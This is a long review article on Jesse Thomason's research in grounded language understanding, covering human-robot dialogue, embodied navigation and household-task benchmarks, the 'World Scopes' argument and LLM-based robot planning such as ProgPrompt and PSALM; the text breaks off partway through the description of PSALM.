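# Jesse Thomason: language and robotics research at UT Austin, Washington, USC and Georgia Tech

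## Education and doctoral research at UT Austin, 2009–2018

Jesse Thomason is a computer scientist who works on language and robots. Thomason earned an undergraduate degree at the University of Pittsburgh and a doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin in 2018. After postdoctoral work at the University of Washington and at Amazon, Thomason founded the GLAMOR lab at the University of Southern California in 2021 and moved to Georgia Tech as an associate professor in 2026.

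Most of this work concerns language grounding, which means connecting words and sentences to perceptions, objects and actions in the world. Thomason's doctoral thesis, *Continually Improving Grounded Natural Language Understanding through Human-Robot Dialog* (2018), opens with the order "Move the light mug from Bob's office to the west, middle pod." To obey, a robot needs facts that somebody can type into a database, such as which room belongs to Bob and that Bob is also called Robert. It also needs to know which objects are mugs and which of those are light. It can learn this only by sensing the objects, because a dictionary explains "light" only with other words.

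Data for this is scarce. Each example requires a person to talk to a robot face to face, and commands collected in an office won't help much in a hospital. Online workers can label thousands of photographs as "red", but someone has to pick up an object to label it "heavy". Thomason's defence slides describe human-robot dialogue as "inherently low-resource" for these reasons. The thesis proposes that the robot learn from the people who give it commands, by asking them questions when it fails to understand and keeping their answers as training data.

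Thomason's interest in dialogue dates from undergraduate work in Pittsburgh, advised by Diane Litman and Jingtao Wang. A 2013 paper from that period examined how learning in a tutoring system relates to accommodation, the tendency of speakers to become more alike in their words, volume and rhythm. In the thesis, Thomason suggests applying this idea in later work by having a robot phrase its questions in constructions it handles well, since people would probably copy them.

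Raymond Mooney supervised Thomason's doctorate at Austin. The robots used in the research came from Peter Stone's Learning Agents Research Group, whose Segway-based machines drove around the computer science building. Stone also sat on the thesis committee, with Scott Niekum and Stefanie Tellex. Thomason wrote several papers with Jivko Sinapov, a postdoctoral researcher at Austin who later became a professor at Tufts, and Aishwarya Padmakumar, a colleague in the Austin AI lab.

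### Learning to parse from clarification questions

A semantic parser is a program that turns a sentence into a formal representation of its meaning that a computer can act on. For "go to Alice's office", the output means "go to the one x such that x is an office and Alice owns x". Thomason's parsers use combinatory categorial grammar, which gives each word a fragment of logic and a grammatical category that determines what the word can combine with. When words combine, their fragments of logic combine too. The 2015 system, which Thomason built with Shiqi Zhang, Mooney and Stone, started from five sentences paired with their meanings and a hand-written lexicon of 105 entries. Neural parsers of the time needed hundreds or thousands of such pairs.

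The system makes up the difference in conversation. It tracks three slots (the action, the item and the recipient) and holds a confidence for every possible filler of each. If a sentence has k possible readings, the confidence c in each filler it mentions becomes

c(1 − α/k) + α/k, with α = 0.95.

If confidence starts at zero, a command with only one interpretation raises confidence in its filler to 0.95. On a floor with ten offices, "Go to the office" raises confidence in each office to only 0.095, so the robot asks which one. Fillers that the sentence leaves out lose half their confidence, which gradually removes the effect of earlier misunderstandings.

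The system learns once the user confirms a goal. In one conversation, a user asked for "the item in slot five", then "calander", then "a day planner". When the goal turned out to be the calendar, the system paired each failed phrase with that meaning and retrained the parser on the pairs.

Thomason's team tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Workers typed commands telling the robot to go to someone's office or bring someone an item. The page showed the item as a picture to avoid suggesting a word for it. The team ran four batches of workers, with about 48 people per condition in each, and retrained the parser after each of the first three. The test goals never appeared in training.

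Delivery dialogues became significantly shorter, but navigation dialogues did not. Thomason attributes the navigation result to one uncooperative worker, who typed only "go" and then settled on a particular person's office, so the parser learned that "go" could mean going to that office. Delivery also had more room for improvement, since the user has to specify both an item and a person.

A smaller trial on a physical robot showed the same pattern. Ten people tried the system before training, and ten others tried it after it had carried out 35 goals over four days in the building. Completed deliveries rose from 20% to 60%, but the rise was not statistically significant with groups this small. The success rate for navigation stayed at 90%. The second group felt significantly better understood than the first.

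### Learning words by touch and sound

The 2015 robot could find a room in its database, but it could not interpret the word "empty". That required perceptual classifiers, which are models trained to predict from sensor data whether a word such as "heavy" applies to an object. Most earlier work trained these classifiers on images alone, but in 2016 Thomason, Sinapov and colleagues added touch and sound.

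A robot arm explored 32 household objects, mostly cups, bottles, cans and other containers. It grasped, lifted, held, lowered, dropped, pushed and pressed each one, five times over, while recording the forces in its joints and the noise. It also looked at each object with a camera. Every pairing of an action with a sense is a context (the sound of dropping, the force of lifting), and there were 18 of them. For each word the system trains one small classifier per context, then combines them:

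G(object) = Σ κ_c × M_c(object), summed over all contexts c.

M_c is the context's average result across the five trials, from −1 (no) to +1 (yes). The weight κ_c measures how reliable the context is for the word, based on how much its results on held-out objects agree with people's labels beyond what chance would give. The sign of the total gives the answer, and its size gives the confidence.

For the word "squishy", the defence slides list weights of 0.5 for the force of pressing, 0.3 for the force of grasping and 0.01 for the visual features from VGG, an image-recognition network. In a hypothetical example, the pressing classifier labels a foam block squishy on all five trials (+1), the grasping classifier on four of five (+0.6), and the visual classifier on none (−1). Ignoring the other contexts, the total is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.67, so the block counts as squishy. The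 visual classifier lowers the total by only 0.01.

The labels came from a version of the game I Spy. A person and the robot sat at a table with four objects and took turns describing one for the other to guess. After its turn, the robot asked whether particular words applied to the object it had described. Forty-two people played. Random guessing would take 2.5 attempts on average. After training on a single set of eight objects, the robot using all its senses needed significantly fewer attempts on objects it had no labels for, while a vision-only version never did. It also agreed better with people's labels, with an F1 score (which balances false alarms against misses) of 0.354, compared with 0.196 for the vision-only version.

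Those are still low scores, and the robot's own descriptions never got good enough to help people guess. Thomason suspects the weights are the cause: a context with only a few examples can score a perfect 1 by luck, which makes the robot too confident when it picks that word. Some of what it learned was sensible. Its use of "tall" correlated with measured height and its use of "small" with low weight. But "blue" also correlated with weight, because of which objects happened to be in the collection.

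### Asking questions that are off the topic

Few people at work will stop to play I Spy with a robot, so in the 2017 study Thomason, Padmakumar, Sinapov, Justin Hart, Stone and Mooney had the robot ask its questions during a task. A person describes an object for the robot to pick out, and before guessing, the robot asks about other objects nearby. The team called this opportunistic active learning. In ordinary active learning, a program chooses which examples it wants labelled from everything available. Here the robot can ask only about nearby objects, and it does so while the person waits for it to pick out the one they described.

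They compared two versions of the robot. The baseline could ask three questions, all about words in the current description. The inquisitive version could ask five, about any word it had heard, so a request for "a blue cylinder" might prompt a question about "heavy". Thirty people took part over three rounds. The inquisitive robot picked the right object more often over the whole study (p = 0.035).

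In the third round both versions followed the baseline's rules and differed only in what they had learned so far. The inquisitive version was still ahead, but with five people per version the gap could easily be chance (p = 0.27). The inquisitive version had also asked more questions as well as broader ones, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from going off topic. It helped that 46 of the 70 descriptive words people used in the last round had come up before.

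According to the defence slides, users found the baseline "less annoying" but the inquisitive robot better for real-world use. The thesis reports that complaints about too many questions were slightly more common for the inquisitive robot in the second round, when it asked off-topic questions, but not in the first, when its extra questions were relevant. Users seem to have minded the irrelevance more than the number of questions. They still rated the inquisitive robot more fun.

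Both studies gave each word one classifier, which can't separate the two meanings of "light" (pale, or not heavy) and wastes data on synonyms like "small" and "little". Thomason and Mooney addressed this problem in separate work in 2017, which was never added to the robot. Their method splits a word into senses by clustering the images and web text associated with it, then merges senses that match. People judged the resulting groups sensible about 84% as often as those in ImageNet, a large hand-built image collection.

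### Choosing which actions to try

The robot takes 0.8 seconds to look at an object and 22 seconds to grasp it. Performing every action once takes 104 seconds, and exploring all 32 objects five times took about 4.5 hours. A robot learning a new word would therefore save time by skipping actions that provide no information about the word's meaning.

The 2018 paper, with Sinapov, Mooney and Stone, uses words the robot already knows to estimate which actions will be informative for a new word. It compares words by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program computes from large amounts of text, so that words with similar uses get similar lists. If the embedding for "squishy" is close to the one for "rigid", and pressing was informative for "rigid", then pressing is probably informative for "squishy" too. The system finds the known words nearest to the new word, multiplies each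 one's reliability weights by its similarity to the new word, and averages the results. It uses those averages until the new word has weights of its own.

In a controlled test with 36 containers that differed only in colour, weight and contents, the guided robot reached high accuracy with fewer actions than one choosing at random. One of the failures came from a set of embeddings that grouped "light" with the colours, so the robot began by looking at the container, which gave it no information about weight.

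With the household objects and the words that I Spy players had used, embeddings alone did no better than treating all actions as equally useful. Asking people which actions they would use to check a word helped, and combining their answers with the embeddings worked best. But the gain was small, since average agreement with the true labels was between roughly 0.66 and 0.69 for every strategy.

### The combined system

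The last part of the thesis combines the parser with the classifiers and trains both from the same conversations. The robot can go to a room, deliver an object to a person, or move an object between rooms. When it hears an unfamiliar word, it checks the word's neighbours in the embeddings. If any of them describes a physical property, the robot asks whether the new word does too, and then whether the new word is a synonym of one already in its vocabulary. It asks a few questions about nearby objects before returning to the command.

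The hard step is working out what a phrase meant when the robot has been told only which object the user had in mind. The 2015 system would have tied "Bob's office" directly to one room and learned nothing about offices. The new version searches for a meaning that fits both the words and the right object. Thomason gives the example of "the heavy mug", where the user has confirmed object 2. The parser scores "the heavy one", a reading that ignores "mug", slightly higher than the full reading, with log-likelihoods of −1 and −1.2. But the classifiers give object 2 a probability of 0.636 of being the heavy one and 0.982 of being the heavy mug. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities to the parser's scores gives −1.45 and −1.22, so the full reading scores higher and becomes a training example.

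The Mechanical Turk experiment compared the initial system, built from 44 annotated commands, with a version that had only its perception retrained and another that had both parts retrained. Workers received a dollar for doing all three tasks. Of the 297 people who submitted training sessions, 162 finished every task, and 113 remained after the team removed repeat visitors and people who had gamed the task. The test groups numbered 44, 50 and 42.

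Thomason scored the results with semantic F1, which compares the task a user confirmed with the task the user was supposed to convey, slot by slot. If the assignment was to move object 2 from room 1 to room 2 (four slots, counting the action) and the user confirmed a delivery of object 2 to a person (three slots), only the object matches, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1/4 and F1 is 0.286.

On this measure, navigation barely improved. Retraining perception accounted for most of the improvement in delivery, and retraining the parser added a little more. Moving objects between rooms improved only when both were retrained. This is the pattern one would hope for, since that task involves an object and two places. However, the gains were modest, and the score also drops when a frustrated user gives up and confirms something wrong. Only ten people per condition got the object-moving task entirely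 right.

Two papers published after Thomason left for Washington used different measures. In *Improving Grounded Natural Language Understanding through Human-Robot Dialog*, Thomason, Padmakumar and colleagues (2019) found that people rated the fully trained system as significantly more usable on all three tasks, but it didn't ask significantly fewer questions. For the journal version, *Jointly Improving Parsing and Perception for Natural Language Commands through Human-Robot Dialog*, Thomason, Padmakumar and colleagues (2020) ran a new study in which each worker now had a single task and the system offered pictures to scroll through when the conversation got stuck.

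| Task | Usability rating out of 7, 2019 (untrained → fully trained) | Clarification questions, 2020 (untrained → fully trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 3.09 → 3.76 (p = 0.01) | 7.8 → 7.6 (p = 0.82) |
| Delivery | 3.20 → 3.87 (p = 0.01) | 13.3 → 10.9 (p = 0.0002) |
| Moving objects | 3.37 → 3.93 (p = 0.04) | 16.5 → 16.3 (p = 0.895) |

Usability ratings of the fully trained system rose again in the 2020 study, but not significantly. The two papers differ in which gains were significant, and delivery is the only task that improved significantly in both. In the 2020 study, retraining only the system's perception significantly reduced the number of questions it needed to move an object, from 16.5 to 14.1, but retraining the parser as well eliminated that gain. Thomason and colleagues attribute this to noise that the new parser training added to the system's understanding of object descriptions.

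The team also put the trained system on a physical robot. An experimenter told it to move "a rattling container" from a lounge to Bob's office. The robot didn't know the word "rattling", so it asked whether the word described a property of objects (yes) and whether it meant the same as "empty" (no), then asked for examples from a nearby table. The experimenter held up a full pill jar and a container half full of beans as objects that rattle, and a red water bottle as one that doesn't. The robot then drove to the lounge, used those three labels to pick out a rattling container, and delivered it.

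The demonstration is impressive, but the robot had already handled every object involved. The whole project used the same 32 objects, with the same eight as targets in training and testing. The classifiers never received labels for those eight, so the system did apply words learned from some objects to others. The project did not test whether it could do this with objects the robot had never handled.

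The commands were also simple. Each had to fit one of three actions with a fixed set of slots, and the team left out negation ("the pod not next to a conference room"). Thomason and colleagues list other simplifications, including the assumptions that users tell the truth and that a word either applies or doesn't, although a heavy mug weighs less than a light suitcase. Because the online workers saw only pictures, they had little reason to use words like "heavy" or "rattling", so the large experiments tested the combined system almost entirely on visible properties. The evidence that it could learn a word by sound during a task is that one demonstration.

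## Postdoctoral work at Washington and Amazon, 2018–2021

After the doctorate, Thomason spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher with Luke Zettlemoyer at the University of Washington, then a year as a visiting academic at Amazon Alexa AI. The USC post was to begin in fall 2021, according to *Jesse Thomason, Ph.D*, a UT Austin profile written during the Amazon year.

Thomason's research moved from a physical robot to simulation in this period. Neural networks that turn images and sentences directly into actions need far more examples than one robot could collect, and a simulator can supply them. A simulator can also reset a kitchen to exactly the same state, so other laboratories can compare their models on the same tasks.

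One drawback of the move was that a simulated agent that receives only camera images has nothing to connect to "heavy" or "rattling", words the Austin robot had learned by lifting objects and listening to them. Another was that most models trained on the new datasets took transcripts of two people talking as input, whereas the Austin robot had asked its own questions and learned from the answers.

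### Navigating without seeing

Before releasing any datasets, Thomason checked some existing ones with Gordon and Bisk in *Shifting the Baseline* (2018). They retrained published models that navigate simulated houses or answer questions about them, with either the images or the words replaced by zeros, and measured how well the models still performed.

In one of these tasks, Room-to-Room, an agent follows written directions through a photographed house, such as "walk past the bar and turn right". In houses it had not seen in training, the full model reached its destination 19.6% of the time, while the same network without images reached it 22.1% of the time. A model with neither images nor words, given only its previous action and the available moves, succeeded 17.1% of the time, more than the random walker that the dataset's creators had used for comparison (16.3%). This is possible because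 the routes are regular. A left turn rarely comes right after a right turn, and an agent that walks an average distance will sometimes stop in the right place.

The result depended on the training method. Those figures come from teacher forcing, in which the agent follows the correct route during training regardless of what it predicts, so it never sees the rest of the house. Under student forcing, the agent follows its own predictions and learns at each step which move would have put it on the shortest path to the goal. Trained this way, the full model scored 21.8% and the version without images scored 13.9%, so vision could help, but the agent had not learned to use it under teacher forcing.

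Question answering had a similar problem. In one dataset, a model that received only the question was right 48.8% of the time, compared with 19.8% for always giving the most common answer and 64.0% for the full model. The answer to half the questions about a bathtub's colour was "grey". Another dataset largely avoided this problem because its creators had randomised what was in each room. The full model scored about 88% on it, and removing either input reduced accuracy almost to chance.

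Thomason and colleagues recommended that every new paper report results with each input removed in turn. A model can beat an agent that moves at random by a wide margin just by learning patterns in the dataset. Its lead over the best single-input model is much better evidence that it has connected words to visual input.

### Vision-and-Dialog Navigation

Room-to-Room provides complete directions at the start, but people seldom give directions that way. For *Vision-and-Dialog Navigation*, Thomason, Murray and colleagues (2019), including Zettlemoyer and the roboticist Maya Cakmak, collected conversations in the same photographed houses. Two online workers received a hint such as "The goal room contains a plant", in a house with two to four plants. One, the Navigator, moved around and could stop to type a question. The other, the Oracle, saw the same view plus the next five steps of the shortest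 route, and replied in words.

The team collected 2,050 conversations in 83 houses for a little over $7,000. The conversations averaged about six messages and 82 words. In a hand-checked sample, more than 90% contained directions that make sense only from where the Navigator is standing, such as "turn slightly to your right".

Splitting the conversations at each exchange produced 7,415 test and training problems. In each one, the model receives the target object, the conversation so far and the view from the Navigator's position. It then moves until it chooses to stop. Its score is how many metres it has cut from the walk to the goal room, so a model that starts 20 metres away and stops 14 metres away scores 6.

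The team also had to decide which route the model should learn to copy. The Oracle's five steps match the words, but Navigators often went further on a hunch about where the room was, and sometimes went the wrong way. The model did best when it learned from the Navigator's route if that route passed through the end of the Oracle's, and from the Oracle's route otherwise.

In unfamiliar test houses, the best model moved 2.35 metres closer to the goal, while human Navigators moved about 8.48 metres closer after the same exchanges. Models without words progressed 1.74 metres and models without images 1.40, so both inputs contributed.

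There is weaker evidence that longer conversations helped the models. A model with the whole dialogue did significantly better than one that knew only the target object (1.90 metres), but not significantly better than one with just the latest question and answer (2.27 metres). The Oracle's perfect knowledge of the route may be part of the reason, since a single good answer is often enough. The guide no longer knows everything in *DialNav* (2025), a later navigation task with its own dataset, RAIN, of 2,231 dialogues.

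### ALFRED

With Mohit Shridhar, Yonatan Bisk, Zettlemoyer and others, Thomason next worked on household chores, which require an agent to change its surroundings as well as navigate them. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) defined seven types of task in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms. A classical planner, which finds a sequence of actions using hand-written rules about what each action requires and changes, produced 8,055 demonstrations averaging 50 actions. Online workers watched videos of the demonstrations and wrote an overall goal ("Rinse off a mug and place it in the coffee maker") and an instruction for each stage, producing 25,743 sets of directions across 120 rooms.

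The planner had access to the location of everything, but the agent gets only images of what is in front of it. It receives the goal and the instructions and chooses from 13 actions: five for moving or looking, seven for handling objects, and one for stopping. To handle an object, it must also mark the object's pixels in the image. Some mistakes are permanent. For example, an agent told to put a clean apple in the refrigerator fails if it slices the only apple.

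Full success means that everything ends up in the right place and condition. There is also a partial score. "Put a hot potato slice on the counter" has four conditions: a potato is sliced, a slice is heated, a slice is on the counter, and the slice on the counter is the heated one. An agent that leaves a cold slice there meets two of the four and scores 50%. A further version of each score penalises detours:

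weighted score = s × L* / max(L*, L)

Here s is the ordinary score, L* is the number of actions in the demonstration and L is the number the agent took. An agent that succeeds in 100 actions where the demonstration took 50 gets half credit.

The first models completed at most 0.5% of the tasks in unfamiliar test rooms. Five people who each tried 20 tasks with the same controls completed 91%. The main model could do some individual steps when it was placed at the right point in a task. In unfamiliar rooms, it scored 89% on heating things, since microwaves look much alike, but only 22% on walking to where it needed to be. Its average across eight kinds of step was 46%, and a task has about 7.5 steps. If the steps were independent, the chance of getting them all right would be 0.46 to the power of 7.5, or about 0.3%, which is close to the 0.4% of tasks it completed.

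Scores on ALFRED have since risen. Its challenge page lists 4.5% for the first contest winners, Van-Quang Nguyen and Takayuki Okatani of Tohoku University. *EPO* (2024) reached 62.4% in unfamiliar test rooms, and Qian, He and colleagues reported 60.8% in *ESCAPE* (2026). Both recent scores are still roughly 30 percentage points below human performance.

Much of this progress has little to do with language. Qian and colleagues reused the language component of FILM, a 2022 system that scored 26.5%, and worked on perception and movement instead. Their agent builds a three-dimensional memory of the room as it goes. When they removed the part that retrieves and updates this memory, success in unfamiliar validation rooms fell from 61.3% to 27.2%. Withholding the step-by-step instructions lowered success on the test set by less than five points. ALFRED's scoring helps explain this, because any hot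 potato slice on any counter counts, so an agent can ignore most of what the workers wrote about which counter to use.

Planning is still hard for systems with few training examples. In *AtomTree*, Zhai, Sha and Li (2026) analysed the failures of FLARE, which has a large language model write the plan after seeing a few examples. Bad plans caused 38.9% of its failures on tasks whose correct plan had up to seven steps, and 68.7% on tasks with longer plans.

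### TEACh

An ALFRED agent can't ask what its instructions mean. At Amazon, Thomason and Aishwarya Padmakumar, the colleague from Austin, led a project that brought back dialogue, with Dilek Hakkani-Tür among the senior researchers. *TEACh* (Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues, 2021), which appeared at a conference in 2022, again paired up online workers. One worker, the Commander, knows the task and can search for objects but can't touch anything. The other, the Follower, can act but has to find out what to do, and either can message the other at any time. The 12 task types range from watering a plant to preparing breakfast. The team paid $105,000 for 4,365 sessions and kept 3,047 successful ones.

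Because people carried out the tasks, the recordings include mistakes and corrections. The rooms are also messier than ALFRED's. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) explains that ALFRED left out any task its planner could not solve, while TEACh left out a room only if a person could not do the task there. In one session the pot doesn't fit in the sink, so it has to be filled another way, such as from a cup.

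*Don't Copy the Teacher* (2022) gives an example of a TEACh conversation in which the Commander asks for coffee in a clean mug and says the mugs are in the microwave. The Follower asks how many, and the Commander replies "One". TEACh tests a model of the Follower in two ways. In the first test, the model sees the conversation and actions up to some point and must continue the task until someone next speaks. In the second, it reads the entire conversation and must do the whole task from the start. To succeed, it must make every change to the room that the task required of the human Follower.

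In unfamiliar test rooms, the best initial model succeeded on 5.68% of the shorter problems and 0.17% of the full tasks. Random actions solved 1.89% of the shorter problems, and a version of the model given no words solved 4.23%, so the conversation helped only a little. The same basic design had scored 8.57% on ALFRED. TEACh has no equivalent human score. People completed about three quarters of the sessions, but that rate isn't equivalent because some sessions failed when a connection dropped, and the test problems come only from sessions that succeeded.

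A third test needs two programs, one for each role, that must communicate. Padmakumar and colleagues spent about 150 hours writing rules by hand for one such pair. The pair completed 24.4% of tasks overall, about half of the coffee tasks, and none of the breakfast tasks. Researchers still use the dataset, and *Functional Cache Grafting* (2026) includes it as a test for agents that write code to control their actions.

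### "Experience Grounds Language"

All three datasets rest on the idea that learning language takes more than reading. Bisk, Ari Holtzman, Thomason and nine co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, argued for this idea in *Experience Grounds Language* (2020). They sort language research into five "World Scopes" according to what the learner has access to, and illustrate the first four by asking whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana.

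| World Scope | What the learner has | What it could work out about the orange |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Corpus | A limited, often annotated collection of text | All three words are nouns for things a person can hold |
| 2. Internet | Potentially everything people have written | Oranges and baseballs both roll |
| 3. Perception | Sight, sound and touch as well | How easily each one deforms, but probably not how much force to use |
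| 4. Embodiment | The ability to act and observe the result | An orange handles like a baseball, but has a peel and is edible like a banana |
| 5. Social | Other people, and the effects of words on them | No example given |

One premise of the argument is that words get their meaning from people using them to communicate, and that the statistics of text are only a by-product of that use. Another is that people tend not to write down what everyone can already see, so text is a skewed record of the world. The argument also draws on evidence from child development, which suggests that children need sensory experience to learn language and have trouble applying what they learn from books and screens to physical objects. Bisk and colleagues also thought that training ever larger models on text was bringing diminishing returns.

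Bisk and colleagues summed up their conclusions in the slogan that you can't learn language from the radio (meaning the internet), from a television or by yourself. They give a test for each part. A learner has not reached the third scope if it can succeed without perception, and *Shifting the Baseline* had measured how well learners do without it. A learner has not reached the fourth if someone could list all its possible actions and their consequences. ALFRED falls short by that standard, and Bisk and colleagues acknowledge that even complex simulations have this limitation. The fifth scope requires goals that the learner can't achieve without cooperating with a person.

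The premise about diminishing returns has held up worst. It relied partly on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Models with between 1.5 and 17 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) all scored below 68%. GPT-3, with 175 billion, scored eight points higher but still got about a quarter of the answers wrong. But GPT-3's developers also reported 86.4% when they put a few worked examples in the prompt, which suggests that many of those errors came from how they posed the task.

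Thomason still held the broader position in 2025. In an abstract posted that January for a talk in Georgia Tech's IC Spring Seminar Series, Thomason wrote that language "carries meaning only when considered alongside that world" and that the prevailing mood in the field misses the most interesting questions.

This can be read as a claim about what meaning is or as a prediction about what models can learn. Experiments can do little to settle the claim about meaning, because if meaning consists in a connection to the world, a text-trained model could answer every question correctly and its answers could still get their meaning from the people who wrote the text. The prediction is easier to test, and in its strongest form it looks wrong.

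Colour is a good test case because it seems to depend entirely on sight. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, 2021) compared how text-trained models represent colour words with a standard map of how similar colours look to people. The two matched significantly better than chance, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. Models can also learn a lot about chores from text. AtomTree uses the language model DeepSeek-V3 to plan ALFRED tasks from a written list of what the agent is holding and has seen. Without training on ALFRED's demonstrations, it did better than earlier planners based on language models.

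Defenders of grounding can reply that the people who wrote the text could see, so it reflects their perception. That explains the colour result, but in making this reply they also concede that some perceptual structure can be learned from text. They can also point out that AtomTree's language model never has to find the tomato, because separate programs recognise objects and steer the agent.

Their best evidence is that text works less well the more a concept depends on the body. *Large Language Models without Grounding Recover Non-Sensorimotor but Not Sensorimotor Features of Human Concepts* (Qihui Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's. Agreement was highest for features unrelated to the senses, lower for sensory features and lowest for those involving movement. Models also trained on images agreed more with people about visual features. This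 is roughly what the World Scopes would predict.

Training on images doesn't by itself prepare a model to act, either. In *Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent*, Bang, Bae and colleagues (2026) tested existing vision-language models on separate skills from ALFRED, such as locating an object and predicting whether an action would succeed, and found key limitations. They also trained a model on those skills, using examples that included failed actions from random exploration of the simulator. Their model improved the average success rate on ALFRED tasks by 8.86% over a baseline trained to imitate demonstrations.

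## Founding the GLAMOR lab at USC and connecting language models to robots, 2021–2025

Thomason joined the University of Southern California (USC) as an assistant professor of computer science in fall 2021 and founded the GLAMOR (Grounding Language in Actions, Multimodal Observations and Robots) lab there. The lab's website lists three research areas: language and perception (learning that "heavy" means weighing more), language and action (learning that "it's hot" is a warning not to touch), and the social world, in which people use words to change what others do and think. These areas closely follow the top three World Scopes of "Experience Grounds Language". A USC Dornsife faculty profile instead gives the third area as lifelong learning through dialogue, the subject of Thomason's thesis.

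Six doctoral students started that fall, according to Thomason's January 2026 CV. Abrar Anwar, Tejas Srinivasan, Ting-Yun Chang and Ishika Singh stayed, and the other two later changed advisors. Among Thomason's USC colleagues, Robin Jia co-advised Chang and Wang Zhu, Erdem Bıyık co-advised Jesse Zhang, and Mohammad Rostami co-advised two students who joined in 2025. Maja Matarić led two projects with Thomason, one on making programming education accessible to people with disabilities and one on a dementia screening tool for families.

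By January 2026 the lab had 11 doctoral students and two doctoral graduates. Thomason's shares of grants and gifts since 2021 totaled about $1.21 million. The largest, $425,000 from the National Science Foundation, is for work with Heather Culbertson on using language to model how textures feel, which returns Thomason to research on touch. Most of the rest came from the US Army and DARPA, the US military's research agency.

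Some of the lab's work did not involve robots. Lee Kezar, a doctoral student from 2022 to 2025, studied how computers can recognise American Sign Language (ASL), for which labelled video is scarce. Signs are made up of parts such as handshape, location and movement, which often hint at the meaning. The sign for "read", for example, shares a V handshape with other signs related to sight. In *The American Sign Language Knowledge Graph*, Kezar, Munikote and colleagues (2024) collected about 71,000 facts about the form and meaning of 5,802 signs. Their system first identifies the parts of a sign in a video, then uses them to work out the sign. It recognised 91% of individual signs, while networks that went straight from video to sign recognised at most 66%. It was much weaker at inferring features of a new sign's meaning (14%) and at choosing the topic of a YouTube video from ten options (36%,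 against 21% for always guessing the most common one). Kezar and colleagues strongly discourage building products on the data without collaborating with signers, especially deaf signers. Thomason also said in USC Viterbi's *New Language Technologies for American Sign Language* (2025) that respecting the language meant working directly with the Deaf community. Kezar went on to a postdoctoral post at Gallaudet University.

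### ProgPrompt

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. That text includes many recipes and household tips, so by 2022 several research groups were using LLMs to plan chores for robots. Some had the LLM score every action the robot could take next, which becomes impractical when there are many actions and objects. Others had the LLM write the plan in ordinary English, but then they had to match a phrase like "reach in and pick up the jar of pickles" to an action the robot could perform, and the objects in the plan might not be in the robot's kitchen.

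In *ProgPrompt* (2022), Singh, Blukis and colleagues had the LLM write the plan as a Python program instead. LLMs are trained on a lot of code, and programmers already have a standard way to state which functions and objects are available. Singh did the work during an internship at the chip company NVIDIA, and Thomason was a co-author.

The prompt looks like an unfinished Python file. It begins with a line importing the actions the robot can perform, such as "find", "grab" and "open", followed by a list of the objects in the room. It then gives three short programs for other chores, including throwing away a lime and washing a mug. The file ends with the name of a new function, such as one for putting salmon in the microwave, and the LLM writes the rest. The user changes the imported actions for a different robot and the list of objects for a different kitchen.

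The example programs contain comments and assertions, so the LLM writes them too. A comment states the next subgoal in English. An assertion checks that something is true before the robot acts and specifies an action to take if it isn't.

For the salmon, the LLM wrote a program with two subgoals, grabbing the salmon and putting it in the microwave. Suppose the robot starts on the far side of the kitchen and the microwave is closed. The program first checks whether the robot is close to the salmon. It isn't, so the robot finds the salmon and then grabs it. The program next checks that the salmon is in the robot's hands, and it is. The robot is not yet close to the microwave, so it goes there. Finally, the program checks whether the microwave is open. It isn't, so the robot opens it and puts the salmon inside. The robot would have skipped opening the microwave if it had already been open.

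Singh's team tested the method in VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities, on ten chores with five attempts at each. The simulator supplied the current state of the relevant objects, and the LLM checked each assertion against it. The table gives the results in the main test home. A "goal condition" is a change the chore should produce, such as the salmon being hot.

| Version | Chores completed | Actions the simulator could execute | Goal conditions met |
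|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, Codex | 40% | 90% | 72% |
| Full method, GPT-3 | 34% | 84% | 65% |
| GPT-3, no assertions | 28% | 82% | 56% |
| GPT-3, no comments | 30% | 65% | 58% |
| GPT-3, neither | 18% | 68% | 42% |
| Earlier method with plans in English, GPT-3 | 0% | 45% | 21% |

Most of the gain over the earlier method came from the program format, since even the version without comments or assertions completed 18% of the chores. Codex, a relative of GPT-3 with extra training on code, did even better. In two other simulated homes, the GPT-3 version completed 56% of the chores, and its average over all three homes was 48%.

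Success rates varied widely between chores. GPT-3's programs always succeeded at throwing away an apple, which is nearly the same as the lime example, and at putting salmon in the fridge. They never succeeded at making toast, washing a plate or microwaving salmon, which takes 11 actions. Some of those failures come from the scoring, which accepts only one final arrangement of the room. An agent that heats the salmon but leaves it on a different surface from the one in the recorded solution fails.

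*ProgPrompt* is sometimes credited with more than it achieved. Its agent completed fewer than half of the chores, but an article in Communications of the ACM reported that it produced the desired action up to 75% of the time, a figure close to the share of goal conditions met. Singh told the magazine that the results were "far from perfect" but better than conventional programming could achieve.

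The team also tried the method on a robot arm with a single action, picking up one object and putting it in or on another. A vision model listed the objects on the table. The arm succeeded in seven of nine trials, which ranged from putting a banana in a bowl to sorting fruit onto a plate and bottles into a box. In one failed trial the gripper slipped, and in the other the system mistook a soup can for a bottle. These trials left out the assertions, which let a robot notice and correct a problem, because the setup couldn't reliably track what had happened on the table. That part of *ProgPrompt* therefore worked only in simulation, where the state of every object is known.

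### Learning the rules for a classical planner

A program written by an LLM can still contain an impossible step, such as filling a cup before taking off its lid. A classical planner, like the one that produced ALFRED's demonstrations, can't produce such a step if its rules are right. But an expert has to write each action's preconditions (what must be true beforehand) and effects.

In *Language Models Can Infer Action Semantics for Symbolic Planners from Environment Feedback*, Zhu, Singh and colleagues (2024) used an LLM to help work out the rules for each action by trial and error. Their method, PSALM, appeared at the NAACL conference in 2025. It starts with the names of the actions, a vocabulary for describing objects, one starting situation and one goal. In a world of stacked blocks, for example, it is given the action name "put-down" but not the rules that the arm must be holding a block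 first and that afterwards the block is on the table and the arm is empty.

PSALM repeats a cycle until it reaches the goal:

1. The LLM proposes a sequence of actions, often continuing a partial plan from the planner. If one of the first ten actions breaks the rules learned so far, the system replaces the rest of those ten with random actions that the rules allow.
2. The simulator runs the sequence until an action fails. It reports what changed after each step and which precondition the failed action lacked.
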